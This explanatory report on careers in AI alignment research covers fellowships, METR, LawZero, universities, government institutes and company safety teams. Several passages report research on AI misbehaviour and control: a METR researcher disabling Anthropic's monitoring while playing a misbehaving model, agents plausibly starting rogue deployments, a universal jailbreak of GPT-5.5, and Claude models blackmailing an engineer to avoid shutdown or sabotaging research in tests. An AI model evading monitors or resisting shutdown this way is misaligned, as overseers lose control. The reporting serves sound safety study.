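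The sample is small and leaves out every organisation whose vacancies can't be collected automatically. It also includes non-research posts, such as chief of staff. Nearly half of the jobs were neither clearly senior nor clearly junior, and a good beginner might get some of those, so the share within reach is probably higher than 6 per cent. But organisations fill many senior posts without advertising them, which would make the junior share of all hiring smaller than the junior share of advertisements. Anthropic's public job board, which mostly lists jobs unrelated to safety, had almost the same proportion of early-career posts.

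The number of people who have completed a fellowship is growing quickly. Weronika Żurek, whose review of the field's talent shortages Thomas-Walters cites, expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish research programmes in 2026. That is more than three times the roughly 600 technical staff McAleese counted across the whole field in 2025. The comparison exaggerates the competition for jobs, since some programmes are part-time, some fellows work on policy, and others return to a degree. Even so, the field cannot have a full-time research post for every fellow.

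### Where former fellows work

MATS ran the most detailed published survey of fellows in early and mid 2024, covering its first four cohorts, from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Seventy-two people replied, 46 per cent of those asked. Of the respondents, 49 per cent had a job or internship in alignment or control and another 29 per cent were doing research independently, so 78 per cent in total were doing alignment work. Just over half of the respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64 per cent had accepted an offer.

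The low response rate leaves a lot of room for error. MATS received 72 replies, a 46 per cent response rate, so it asked about 157 people. Of those who replied, 78 per cent, or 56 people, were doing alignment work. If none of the 85 who did not reply were doing alignment work, the true share would be about 36 per cent. If all of them were, it would be about 90 per cent. Both extremes are unlikely. People doing alignment work were probably more willing to answer, and if the others were half as likely to be doing it, the share would be about 57 per cent.

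MATS has since published figures for all its alumni. In 2025 it said that 80 per cent of those who had graduated before that year were working in AI safety or security. The latest figure, for people who graduated before 2026, is 75 per cent. If these figures are roughly right, the worst case for the 2024 survey was much too pessimistic. But the new figures cover a broader category than the survey did, since AI safety and security includes policy and misuse prevention. The fall may mean that more people are leaving, that newer cohorts are finding it harder to get work, or that recent graduates have had less time to look.

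Within five months of the end of its spring 2024 extension, MATS checked what the participants were doing. Sixty-one per cent were working full time on AI safety, but only 6 per cent had a post at a technical safety organisation. A third were independent researchers, 22 per cent were doing PhDs, and 17 per cent had not found work by December 2024. Most had hoped to join a frontier AI company, but MATS found no clear case of any of them doing so. The percentages suggest a group of about 18 people, too few to say much about fellows in general. In this group, though, working on AI safety soon after the fellowship often meant independent research, which is less secure than a job.

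The widest dataset is Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* (2026), which covers 647 people from nine fellowships. MATS supplied 218 of them, but several of the other programmes, including GovAI and Talos, specialise in governance. Clay found that 21.5 per cent had done at least one other fellowship, with 12.4 per cent doing one before, 11.1 per cent doing one after, and some doing both. The share who did another afterwards varied a good deal between programmes, and was 6.9 per cent at MATS and 20.2 per cent at ERA, a Cambridge programme.

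Since so few had done an earlier fellowship, most people apparently enter the selective programmes without first completing all the junior ones. Clay warns that fellows are less likely to list junior programmes on LinkedIn, the source of the data. Among the links Clay could trace, SPAR was the programme most often found with MATS in a fellow's history, with 13 cases.

About 80 per cent of the people in the dataset were still working in AI safety. In a reply to a reader, Clay gave a rougher estimate that 4.5 per cent, or around 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies outside their safety teams. He calls the 80 per cent figure "directional" and says it may only be in the right range. He worked quickly, partly with AI tools, and judged each case by eye because he had no formal definition of AI safety work. His choice of fellowships was somewhat arbitrary, and the data leave out anyone who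 does not mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. People who have left the field may be less inclined to mention it, which would make the share who stayed look too high.

### Why these figures do not show what fellowships cause

Fellowships choose people who are already capable and keen to enter the field, many of whom would probably have got in by another route. In the 2024 MATS survey, 30 per cent of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters considers this possibly the most important result in the report, because people that determined are the most likely to have found alignment work anyway. A programme could therefore have an excellent placement rate because it selects good applicants, even if it teaches them nothing.

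Asking fellows what difference the programme made is only a partial solution. Among MATS respondents, 78 per cent said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it, but this figure combines two very different answers. Such testimony is more convincing when it explains how the programme helped. For example, Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, the evaluation organisation he runs, almost certainly would not exist without MATS, because its founders got to know one another and one another's work there.

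If a fellow gets a job that the employer would otherwise have given to an equally good candidate, the fellowship has changed who does the work without adding to it. This must happen fairly often, because so many fellows compete for junior posts. It is less likely when a fellow starts an organisation or has a rare skill.

A comparison with similar people who did not get a place would help show what difference a programme makes. Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programmes in the audit had published one, and that only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. BlueDot, for example, says that 25 per cent of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but does not define an impactful role or give the number of graduates. Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving, a major funder, had investigated the impact of MATS in detail but never published the results.

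Thomas-Walters proposes that programmes use scores they already hold to compare the applicants they only just accepted with those they only just rejected. This method, called regression discontinuity, works if small differences in score near the cut-off are mostly noise. Some evidence suggests they are. When one senior researcher looked back at 60 junior colleagues, the differences between the first and later ratings of their promise had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. A programme could check whether people on each side of the cut-off were working full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Most cohorts are too small to give a clear answer alone, so several programmes would have to combine their data. The result would apply only to borderline applicants, but a fellowship may do most of its good through its best few fellows.

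Kidd's main objection is that MATS aims to get talented people into the field as fast as possible, including those who would have arrived eventually. On that view, a fellow who starts work a year early counts as a success even if they would have had the same career without the fellowship. The same comparison could also test whether MATS speeds up entry, by measuring how long accepted and rejected applicants took to find their first job.

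## Where do alignment researchers work outside the AI companies?

Outside the AI companies, most alignment researchers work for nonprofits, universities or government institutes, or live on grants. Their pay varies widely. METR advertises salaries of up to $503,000, while a fellow on a MATS extension receives about $92,000 a year. METR and a few government teams can examine unreleased models, but only on terms the companies accept. Almost everyone else studies open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, or uses the same public products as any customer.

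### METR and other research nonprofits

METR, in Berkeley, studies whether AI companies are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. Its researchers used to measure mainly what agents could do. They now also ask whether an agent might do something nobody intended, and whether anyone would notice and be able to stop it. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded METR in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. In November 2026, METR listed 25 technical staff.

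Redwood Research, another Berkeley nonprofit, works mainly on control and helped METR investigate the attack on Hugging Face. FAR.AI, also a Berkeley nonprofit, looks for weaknesses in AI systems. Its researchers helped show that an amateur could beat a superhuman Go program with a strategy that another AI had discovered.

METR's pay has risen steeply. In an older notice on its site, METR offered $158,000 to $276,000. In March 2026 it offered $250,000 to $450,000 for a *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, and in another notice that year it offered $286,000 to $503,000 for a *Member of Technical Staff*. METR says on its *Careers* page that its salaries are competitive with those at leading AI companies, but Barnes told Business Insider in September that it was struggling to hire enough researchers.

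A new recruit at METR would not necessarily choose what to study, because METR was hiring mainly for the team that improves its tests and runs them on the latest models. That work requires software engineering and reliable execution more than original science.

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier companies. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative hosted by TED), individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, several foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute. The European AI Office pays it a small amount for technical help. Barnes has linked the refusal of company payments to METR's independence. But the companies give METR extensive free access to their models, for research and engineering as well as evaluations, and it would struggle to do its current work without that access.

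METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) depended on this access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal model and read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored their agents. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it robust against a determined effort to shut it down.

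A METR researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the researcher disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitoring software with only modest effort. The software wasn't reading the researcher's notes, and would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had been. This matters because current models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. Nobody could have run this test on a public chatbot, because the monitors existed only inside the company.

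The companies' terms affected what METR published. Any company could have withdrawn without explanation before approving the release of its private information, and could remove or disguise that information in the public report. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. One reader commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR could hardly produce a public ranking of companies by safety on these terms.

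METR still criticises the companies in public. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. One of METR's objections was that the report relied on a staff survey too small and too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly object to without revealing the hidden text. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter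 of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

A separate METR study shows how much redactions can matter. METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that the details could help other developers go faster. He may be right, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement about how much Anthropic has sped up.

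METR's staff also have to keep some information secret from one another. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and the most restricted stays within small groups. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six evaluators are doing. A researcher who wants to discuss every result openly would probably find this frustrating.

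### LawZero

METR studies the companies' models, whereas LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, wants to build a different kind of AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, launched LawZero in June 2025. It grew out of Mila, the Quebec AI institute he also founded.

LawZero calls its design Scientist AI. Bengio argues that the usual training teaches a language model to imitate human motives and to please its users, even when that requires dishonesty. A Scientist AI would instead learn to estimate how likely a statement is to be true.

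In an April 2026 interview with Wiblin, Bengio explained how the training would work. LawZero would label most of the text as something somebody said, and a smaller part, such as mathematical proofs, measurements and program output, as fact. The model would learn to explain why people say what they do. If many people say the Earth is flat, for example, the best explanation is that they hold a false belief. Someone could then ask the model how likely an action proposed by another company's agent is to cause harm, and block the agent if the probability is too high. Bengio also thinks the same model could become a safe agent by estimating which actions would achieve a goal without causing harm.

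LawZero plans to train small models in this way from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It also plans to adapt existing open-weight models, which is quicker but loses the mathematical guarantees Bengio hopes for. Critics doubt that those guarantees would hold in practice, and suspect that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter.

Money has been one of the main obstacles. LawZero started with $30 million from donors including Skype founding engineer Jaan Tallinn, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Bengio expected this to pay for about 18 months of basic research, according to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*. The Logic also reported a major grant from the Gates Foundation. By April 2026, LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors.

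In September the governments of Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to LawZero. In an open letter the following month, Bengio (2026) gave the amount as more than $200 million, about six times what donors had given by April. LawZero plans to hire more researchers, open a Berlin office and build its own computing infrastructure in Canada (LawZero, 2026).

The commitment shows that work outside the companies can be large, but it is far short of the billions that Bengio thinks it would cost to build a Scientist AI on the scale of the best commercial models. LawZero can test whether its method makes small models more honest, but it cannot yet test the method on frontier models.

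LawZero's new funding makes it dependent on new backers. It became a nonprofit partly to protect its work from market and government pressure, as BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* notes. Its largest backers are now two governments whose ministers describe Scientist AI as a way to strengthen their technological sovereignty. It also accepted a donation of computing resources in July (LawZero, 2026) from NVIDIA, which sells chips to the companies whose methods Bengio criticises. Neither relationship proves that anyone has influenced the research, but a minister might lose patience if the project produces theorems before it produces products.

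LawZero seems to pay much less than METR. A job board lists LawZero's *AI Safety Research Scientist (ML focus)* role at C$80,000 to C$120,000, or roughly US$57,000 to US$86,000, although the range may be the board's own estimate. In one of its job notices, LawZero also offers a pension contribution of 4 per cent of salary and a further 8 per cent for savings or bonuses.

LawZero's jobs suit several kinds of researcher. It has advertised for a *Senior ML Research Scientist* to design new models, adapt existing ones and turn mathematicians' ideas into working algorithms. Its *Mathematical Scientist, AI Safety Research* post is theoretical, one of the few openings for people who prefer proofs to experiments. LawZero has also advertised for a director to build an evaluations team independent of the main research. Staff can contribute their own ideas, but the jobs don't suit anyone who thinks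 Bengio's approach is mistaken.

### Universities

Universities give researchers more freedom to choose a question, especially one that may lead nowhere. For example, Collin Burns was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, when he led the study mentioned earlier, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). He, Haotian Ye and colleagues searched language models for knowledge without using human-labelled answers.

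Some alignment researchers work at universities. "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" (2022), for example, came from UC Berkeley and Peking University. The researchers turned each question into a pair of statements, one for "yes" and one for "no", and recorded a model's internal activity as it processed each. They then looked for a pattern in this activity that could be used to classify exactly one statement in each pair as true. Across six models, this method was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly. It also remained accurate when the researchers prompted the models to give wrong answers.

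A company could have run the same experiment, but the experiment had no obvious commercial use and might well have failed. At the university, a student had time to try it and could use open-weight models to study the internal activity. University groups generally can't study how a frontier model changes during training, because they don't have its intermediate versions or training data. For example, they can't find out when a model such as Claude first begins to flatter its users.

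Professors can choose their subjects and publish without asking a company, unless they have signed an agreement to get access. Students have less freedom because they usually need a supervisor who is interested in the same question. Both depend on grants to pay for computing.

In July 2025, the British and Canadian governments announced one of the larger sources of funding for alignment research outside the AI companies. The programme offers grants of up to C$1.8 million for work in fields including computer science and cognitive science (Government of Canada, 2025). It also offers dedicated computing for experiments that universities could not normally afford, and private investment for alignment ideas with commercial potential. The maximum grant would pay about three METR researchers for a year at the middle of METR's salary range, or could support a small group of doctoral students for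 several years.

Academic pay is low by the standards of the field. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, gives median salaries of $80,000 to $124,000 for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics, and says an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Computer science professors usually earn more than philosophers, so the gap is probably smaller for most alignment researchers. Hashim thinks access may tempt academics even more than money. Several economists and philosophers who study AI left universities for AI companies in 2026, and each move removes an independent critic.

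The academic calendar is another problem. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and had GPT-5.6 ready by late June. A group that submitted a paper on GPT-5.5 in May to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would have waited until September for a decision and until December to present it. Most researchers post their papers online in the meantime, but they cannot speed up hiring or the annual intake of doctoral students. A professor who wins a grant in the spring may not have a new student until the autumn of the following year.

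### Government institutes

Governments run their own research teams and fund outside research. The best-known government team is the UK's AI Security Institute, whose staff test new models and study alignment. For example, Bowkis and colleagues there analysed which research tasks are hardest to automate. The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

OpenAI gave the British institute enough access to GPT-5.5 to test both the model's hacking ability and its safeguards against misuse. The model could complete a simulated attack on a company's network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. The institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round the safeguards on a wide range of forbidden requests. This is misuse testing rather than alignment research in the strict sense, but the same kind of access would let staff test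 an unreleased model for deception.

OpenAI changed the safeguards and said that its own outside testers had confirmed the improvement. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final version, so it could not say whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI also did not have to follow the institute's advice. A government institute could do this kind of study if it had a legal right to inspect the finished system, but at present it relies on the company's cooperation.

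Taxpayers fund the institute, so its researchers don't have to look for donors. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs paying between £65,000 and £145,000, depending on seniority. This is good pay for a British civil servant, but even the top of the range is well below METR's minimum. Staff can publish much of their research, though they have to protect the companies' secrets and any findings that might help an attacker.

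Ministers can also change an institute's priorities. In 2025, the British and American governments both removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI Safety Institutes. The British institute still funds and publishes alignment research, so a new name need not change the daily work much. Still, a researcher who joins a government body has to accept that an election may change its agenda.

### Independent research on grants

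Independent researchers have the most freedom but the least security. They propose a project to a funder, receive enough money to live on for several months, and publish when they have something to report. Some do this between jobs, while others prefer it or want to pursue an idea that no employer will support.

Nobody seems to publish reliable figures on what these researchers earn. The best guide is what fellowships pay people who continue their research afterwards. A full year at the MATS extension rate comes to $92,160, without the pension or job security that usually come with a permanent post.

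Small organisations face similar limits. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*, a page in an unofficial database, lists grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Tallinn and other donors. They include $55,000 for a small research group called Orthogonal in 2023 and $170,000 for a professor's laboratory at Cornell in 2025. The most a MATS fellow can spend on computing in one month is more than a quarter of Orthogonal's grant.

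With so little money, researchers have to choose cheap experiments. Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues did so in an August 2026 study that grew out of LASR Labs, a research programme in London. They tested "activation oracles", language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Researchers hope to use these to detect faults that don't show in a model's answers. They often make the oracle from a copy of the model they want to examine.

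Fornasiere and colleagues made one open-weight model obsessed with Italian food and another with military submarines, then trained an oracle from each. Each oracle could detect the other model's obsession but tended to miss its own. According to MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026), the same thing happened with 20 models that each had a secret word. An auditor who builds an oracle from a model with a hidden fault may therefore miss that fault.

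The project shows that a small outside team can use models anyone can download to find a serious weakness in activation oracles, a method that several people at Anthropic helped develop. The team posted the result on LessWrong without having to ask a company or wait for a journal. But they could not test whether an oracle built from Claude has the same blind spot. Someone at Anthropic would have to do that, because the test requires Claude's internal activity.

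A researcher with six months of funding may have to start the next grant application after three or four months, before the first project has produced much. The safest choice is then a question that will yield a publishable answer quickly. Independent researchers can work on anything in principle, but they depend on funders, who told MATS in 2024 that they wanted more proposals within established directions. A very unusual idea may therefore go unfunded.

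The isolation of independent research is harder to measure. Without a colleague nearby to point out that a result comes from a bug, an independent researcher may not find out for weeks. Shared offices such as Constellation and regular meetings with a former mentor help. A new researcher without either would usually learn more in a job, even a less interesting one.

These jobs are riskier because the field depends on a few donors. Tallinn gave money to LawZero and funded a 2025 grant to METR. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, also supported LawZero. If one large donor lost interest or money, several employers might have to cut jobs at once, and the people laid off would compete for the same grants. Government funding reduces this risk, although officials can withdraw it too.

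### For-profit evaluation companies

Some businesses also test AI models, and can sell their services instead of seeking donations. LMArena, which ranks models by asking people to compare their answers, raised $150 million from investors in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion. By December 2025, its evaluation service was earning revenue at a rate of more than $30 million a year. In 2025 the US government's AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, as its first independent evaluator, according to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*.

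These companies have different incentives from METR's. LMArena (2026) sells evaluations to AI companies, and says that OpenAI, Google and xAI use its results to improve their models. So it has a reason to measure what its customers want to improve, which is often usefulness rather than alignment. An evaluator that depends on such customers may also hesitate to publish a damaging result. METR has a similar problem, because it could lose its access, but a harsh report would not directly reduce its income.

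Commercial safety work can still be worthwhile. A company with many customers can afford to lose one, and some clients would pay for an honest warning before they release a faulty product. Applicants should ask who pays for the work, who can stop its publication, and whether the company has ever published something that a major customer disliked.

### The settings compared

| Setting | Who pays | Pay | Models and computing | Freedom | Main weaknesses |
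|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors; companies provide free model use | $286,000 to $503,000 | Some unreleased models and internal data | Can criticise companies, which can redact private information | Companies control access |
| LawZero | Donors, Canada and Germany | Possibly C$80,000 to C$120,000 | Open-weight models; its own computing planned | Staff work on Scientist AI | Needs billions to reach the frontier |
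| Universities | University budgets and grants | Median of $80,000 to $124,000 for professors in three other fields | Mostly open-weight models; computing often scarce | High for professors, lower for students | Slow calendar; staff leave for companies |
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | £65,000 to £145,000 in 2025 | Some unreleased models | Ministers set priorities; some findings stay secret | Cannot compel companies to cooperate |
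| Independent grants | A few donors and fellowship programmes | About $92,000 a year at the MATS extension rate | Mostly open-weight models; small budgets | High, if a funder likes the idea | Short grants; isolation |

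## What do safety teams inside AI companies do and offer?

Safety staff at an AI company can study models before release, use the company's own training methods and change a widely used product. Few outside researchers can do any of this. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have several safety teams. Some staff mainly test ideas, while others put those ideas into finished models. Two recent OpenAI job postings list salaries between $295,000 and $500,000, plus shares in the company. But staff usually have less say over what they study, and the company limits what they can publish or discuss with outsiders.

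### The teams

None of the three companies publishes a headcount for its safety teams, but they say more about what the teams do.

| Company | Team | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment | Trains Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and tests whether it is |
| Anthropic | Interpretability | Studies how language models work internally |
| Anthropic | Frontier Red Team | Finds out what models can do in hacking, biology and autonomous operation |
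| Anthropic | Societal Impacts | Studies how people use AI |
| OpenAI | Alignment Oversight | Builds systems that supervise agents, and uses the results to train later models |
| OpenAI | Agent Safety | Trains agents to avoid harmful actions, and measures whether the training worked |
| OpenAI | Misalignment Research | Demonstrates how models could go badly wrong, and turns the demonstrations into tests |
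| OpenAI | Preparedness | Tracks dangerous capabilities and plans safeguards against them |
| OpenAI | Safety Engineering | Builds the software that enforces safeguards in products |
| Google DeepMind (2024) | AGI Alignment | Works on interpretability and on ways to supervise more capable models |
| Google DeepMind (2024) | Frontier Safety | Tests for dangerous capabilities |

Only some of what safety teams do is alignment research in the strict sense. At Anthropic, the Alignment team does most of it and works out what character Claude should have. Anthropic describes its Interpretability team's work as a foundation for safety. The Frontier Red Team and Societal Impacts now belong to the Anthropic Institute, a group led by co-founder Jack Clark that tells the public what the company is learning about the effects of AI.

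OpenAI reorganised its safety teams in July 2026. They now report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. The change may well give it that role, but it also makes one executive responsible for both research progress and the teams that might have to slow it down.

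The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, which OpenAI denied. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the two accounts largely agree about who does the work. Separate leaders handle subjects such as biological and cyber risk, and OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The accounts differ on whether these people still form a team. Anyone applying for a Preparedness post, such as OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, should ask who would manage them and who, if anyone, looks at all the risks together.

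The entries for Google DeepMind follow a description that its safety leaders gave in 2024, so the division of work may have changed since.

### How a finding reaches a model or a release decision

Safety researchers can affect a product by changing how the company trains it, or by giving senior staff a reason to hold it back.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a safety review that a model has to pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. It matters that a model's alignment is tested before staff use it, because an agent can do damage inside the company long before any customer sees it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, and a board committee oversees the process.

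The board committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026). In September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in alignment tests. Researchers who design such tests can therefore affect a release without having authority over it.

OpenAI wants to apply similar checks earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers be required to document a model's safety before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally they would write a "safety case", the kind of structured, evidence-based argument that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that nobody can yet write a safety case for AI as rigorous as those in these industries.

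A safety team's findings can improve later models without delaying the release of the current one. In 2025, Claude 4 became the first model family whose alignment Anthropic researchers assessed during training. They found several problems, including attempts to blackmail people in fictional scenarios. Anthropic released the Claude 4 models anyway and changed how it trained later ones.

### Research posts and implementation posts

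MATS Research found in its 2025 interviews that frontier AI companies treat safety research and implementation as different jobs. Researchers explore new ideas and test whether they work. Implementers must build the successful ones into a commercial model without making the model worse at anything else.

Suppose a researcher finds a set of training examples that makes a small model more willing to admit mistakes. An implementer adds the examples to the full training run and finds that the model now apologises for correct code. The implementer then has to adjust the mix of training data until the model is more honest but still follows instructions, gets facts right and programs well. Outsiders can't really practise this, because they don't have the production system and don't have to meet its competing requirements.

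Implementation posts require senior software engineering skills, and companies mostly fill them with engineers they already employ. A fellow from an outside programme has a better chance of getting a research post, especially with experience in a specialty such as evaluations.

OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* is a senior research post. The researcher will create realistic demonstrations of models going wrong, turn them into tests, study why safeguards fail, and write papers for readers inside or outside the company. OpenAI wants a strong research record and at least four years' experience in a field such as AI security. It is also advertising an opening for outside engineers.

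OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* job is closer to implementation, despite the title. The person hired will look for failures in real incidents, turn them into training data and tests, and work with other teams to put the fixes into large training runs. OpenAI does not require previous safety work and welcomes people who have only recently become interested in safety, so the job is a realistic target for a strong machine-learning engineer who has never done a fellowship.

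Other jobs at OpenAI combine the two kinds of work. The *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* joins a team that studies how people could supervise much more intelligent systems and also runs tools that review code and monitor agents today. The *Technical Lead, Safety Research* sets research directions and adds new methods to the company's main models. By contrast, the *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering* mostly builds reliable tools from other people's ideas.

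The research post pays $295,000 to $445,000 and the Agent Safety post $380,000 to $500,000, both with equity. METR's latest salary range is almost the same, so salary alone is a weak reason to choose OpenAI over METR. Equity may be a stronger one, since a nonprofit has no shares to offer. These salaries are far higher than those at a university or government institute, or on an independent grant.

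### The case for joining

Shortly before joining a frontier company's safety team, Bilal Chughtai wrote an essay setting out the arguments for and against doing so. He resigned in 2026, but the essay is still a good account of why a careful person might accept such a job.

He puts access to models and computing power high on his list. Researchers who test a model's dangerous abilities, build model organisms or look for ways to supervise systems more capable than people benefit from working directly with the newest models. Interpretability research increasingly requires a lot of computing power. The company's private models may also speed up the rest of a researcher's work if they are well ahead of the public ones.

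Safety teams have to compete for this computing power. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety in a sample week in July 2026. The share was 12 per cent for research driven by AI systems. Anthropic chose the week and has not disclosed what it spends on safety. A small share of a frontier company's computing power is still worth far more than the $15,000 or so a month that the better-funded fellowships provide.

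Chughtai also stressed how quickly a finding can reach a working product from inside a company. An outside researcher has to publish a result and hope that somebody at a company reads it, believes it and changes their plans. Inside, the researcher's own managers are supposed to persuade the people in charge of the model, though Chughtai warned that they won't always succeed. This speed matters more if very powerful AI is only a few years away, because an outside result may arrive too late.

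He thought that much of the companies' experimental safety research was the best in the world, and that newcomers would improve faster by working alongside the people doing it. Employees also learn things that are hard to learn from papers, such as what goes into the design of a model, who decides when to release it, and how internal politics affects that decision. They can use this knowledge if they later move into government or start an organisation. Savings from the salary also let them take a riskier job later or give money to other people's work.

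Chughtai's most contentious argument was that making the employer more powerful might be good. A company that would handle advanced AI more responsibly than its rivals could set a better example, do more safety research with its models and argue for sensible laws. He pointed out that not every company can be more responsible than its rivals. Employees also have an obvious reason to believe that theirs is.

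Company safety teams still have much more access than outsiders, but the gap has narrowed for a few outside groups. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluation groups, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the project, the groups can use unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can question the researchers responsible. Apollo is sending six people for four months. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but said they fell short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September. The agreements also cover specific assessments, so they are of little use to a researcher who wants to follow a new idea through several generations of a model.

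### An example: "Teaching Claude Why"

*Teaching Claude Why*, a study by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), is one of the clearest examples of what inside access makes possible. The researchers wanted to stop Claude from behaving badly in scenarios like those in which it had resorted to blackmail. In the best-known scenario, Claude works as an agent with access to a company's email and learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of trials, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work.

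Kutasov and colleagues suspected a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations without tools. When the model acted as an agent in a dramatic situation, it seemed to fall back on what it had learned in pre-training about how AIs behave, much of it probably from science fiction. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

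The team generated about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced similar dilemmas and declined to act unethically, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. Across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, the average rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. The team then produced new examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values before declining. Training on these reduced the rate to about 3 per cent, and a dataset nearly three times as large reduced it to about 1 per cent.

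In a different dataset, a user rather than the AI could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and asks Claude for advice. Claude wrote the conversations, then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of the imitation tests. When the team left out the rewriting, the rate rose to 19 per cent, almost as high as with no extra training. The quality of the reasoning evidently mattered far more than the subject of the conversation.

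The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Other experiments, on a smaller type of Claude model, showed that the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, which could have erased them.

Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, about six months after Claude 4. It reports that every model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. That score is less impressive for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic had trained both on close imitations of the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

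Opus 4.5's better behaviour in those situations is stronger evidence that the newer methods work, but Anthropic improved other parts of its training at the same time, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to them. Later models may also have been trained on text about the blackmail scenario, which Anthropic published in 2025. The experimental models could not have been, because their pre-training ended before then. Kutasov and colleagues accept that their tests cover a limited set of situations and could miss others in which Claude would do harm.

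An outsider could have done much of this work. Three million tokens is a small dataset, and a fellow with a modest budget could train an open-weight model on it and run the same kinds of tests. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion of *Teaching Claude Why* pointed to closely related Anthropic research that used open Llama and Qwen models. The researchers released their trained versions, so others can check and extend that work.

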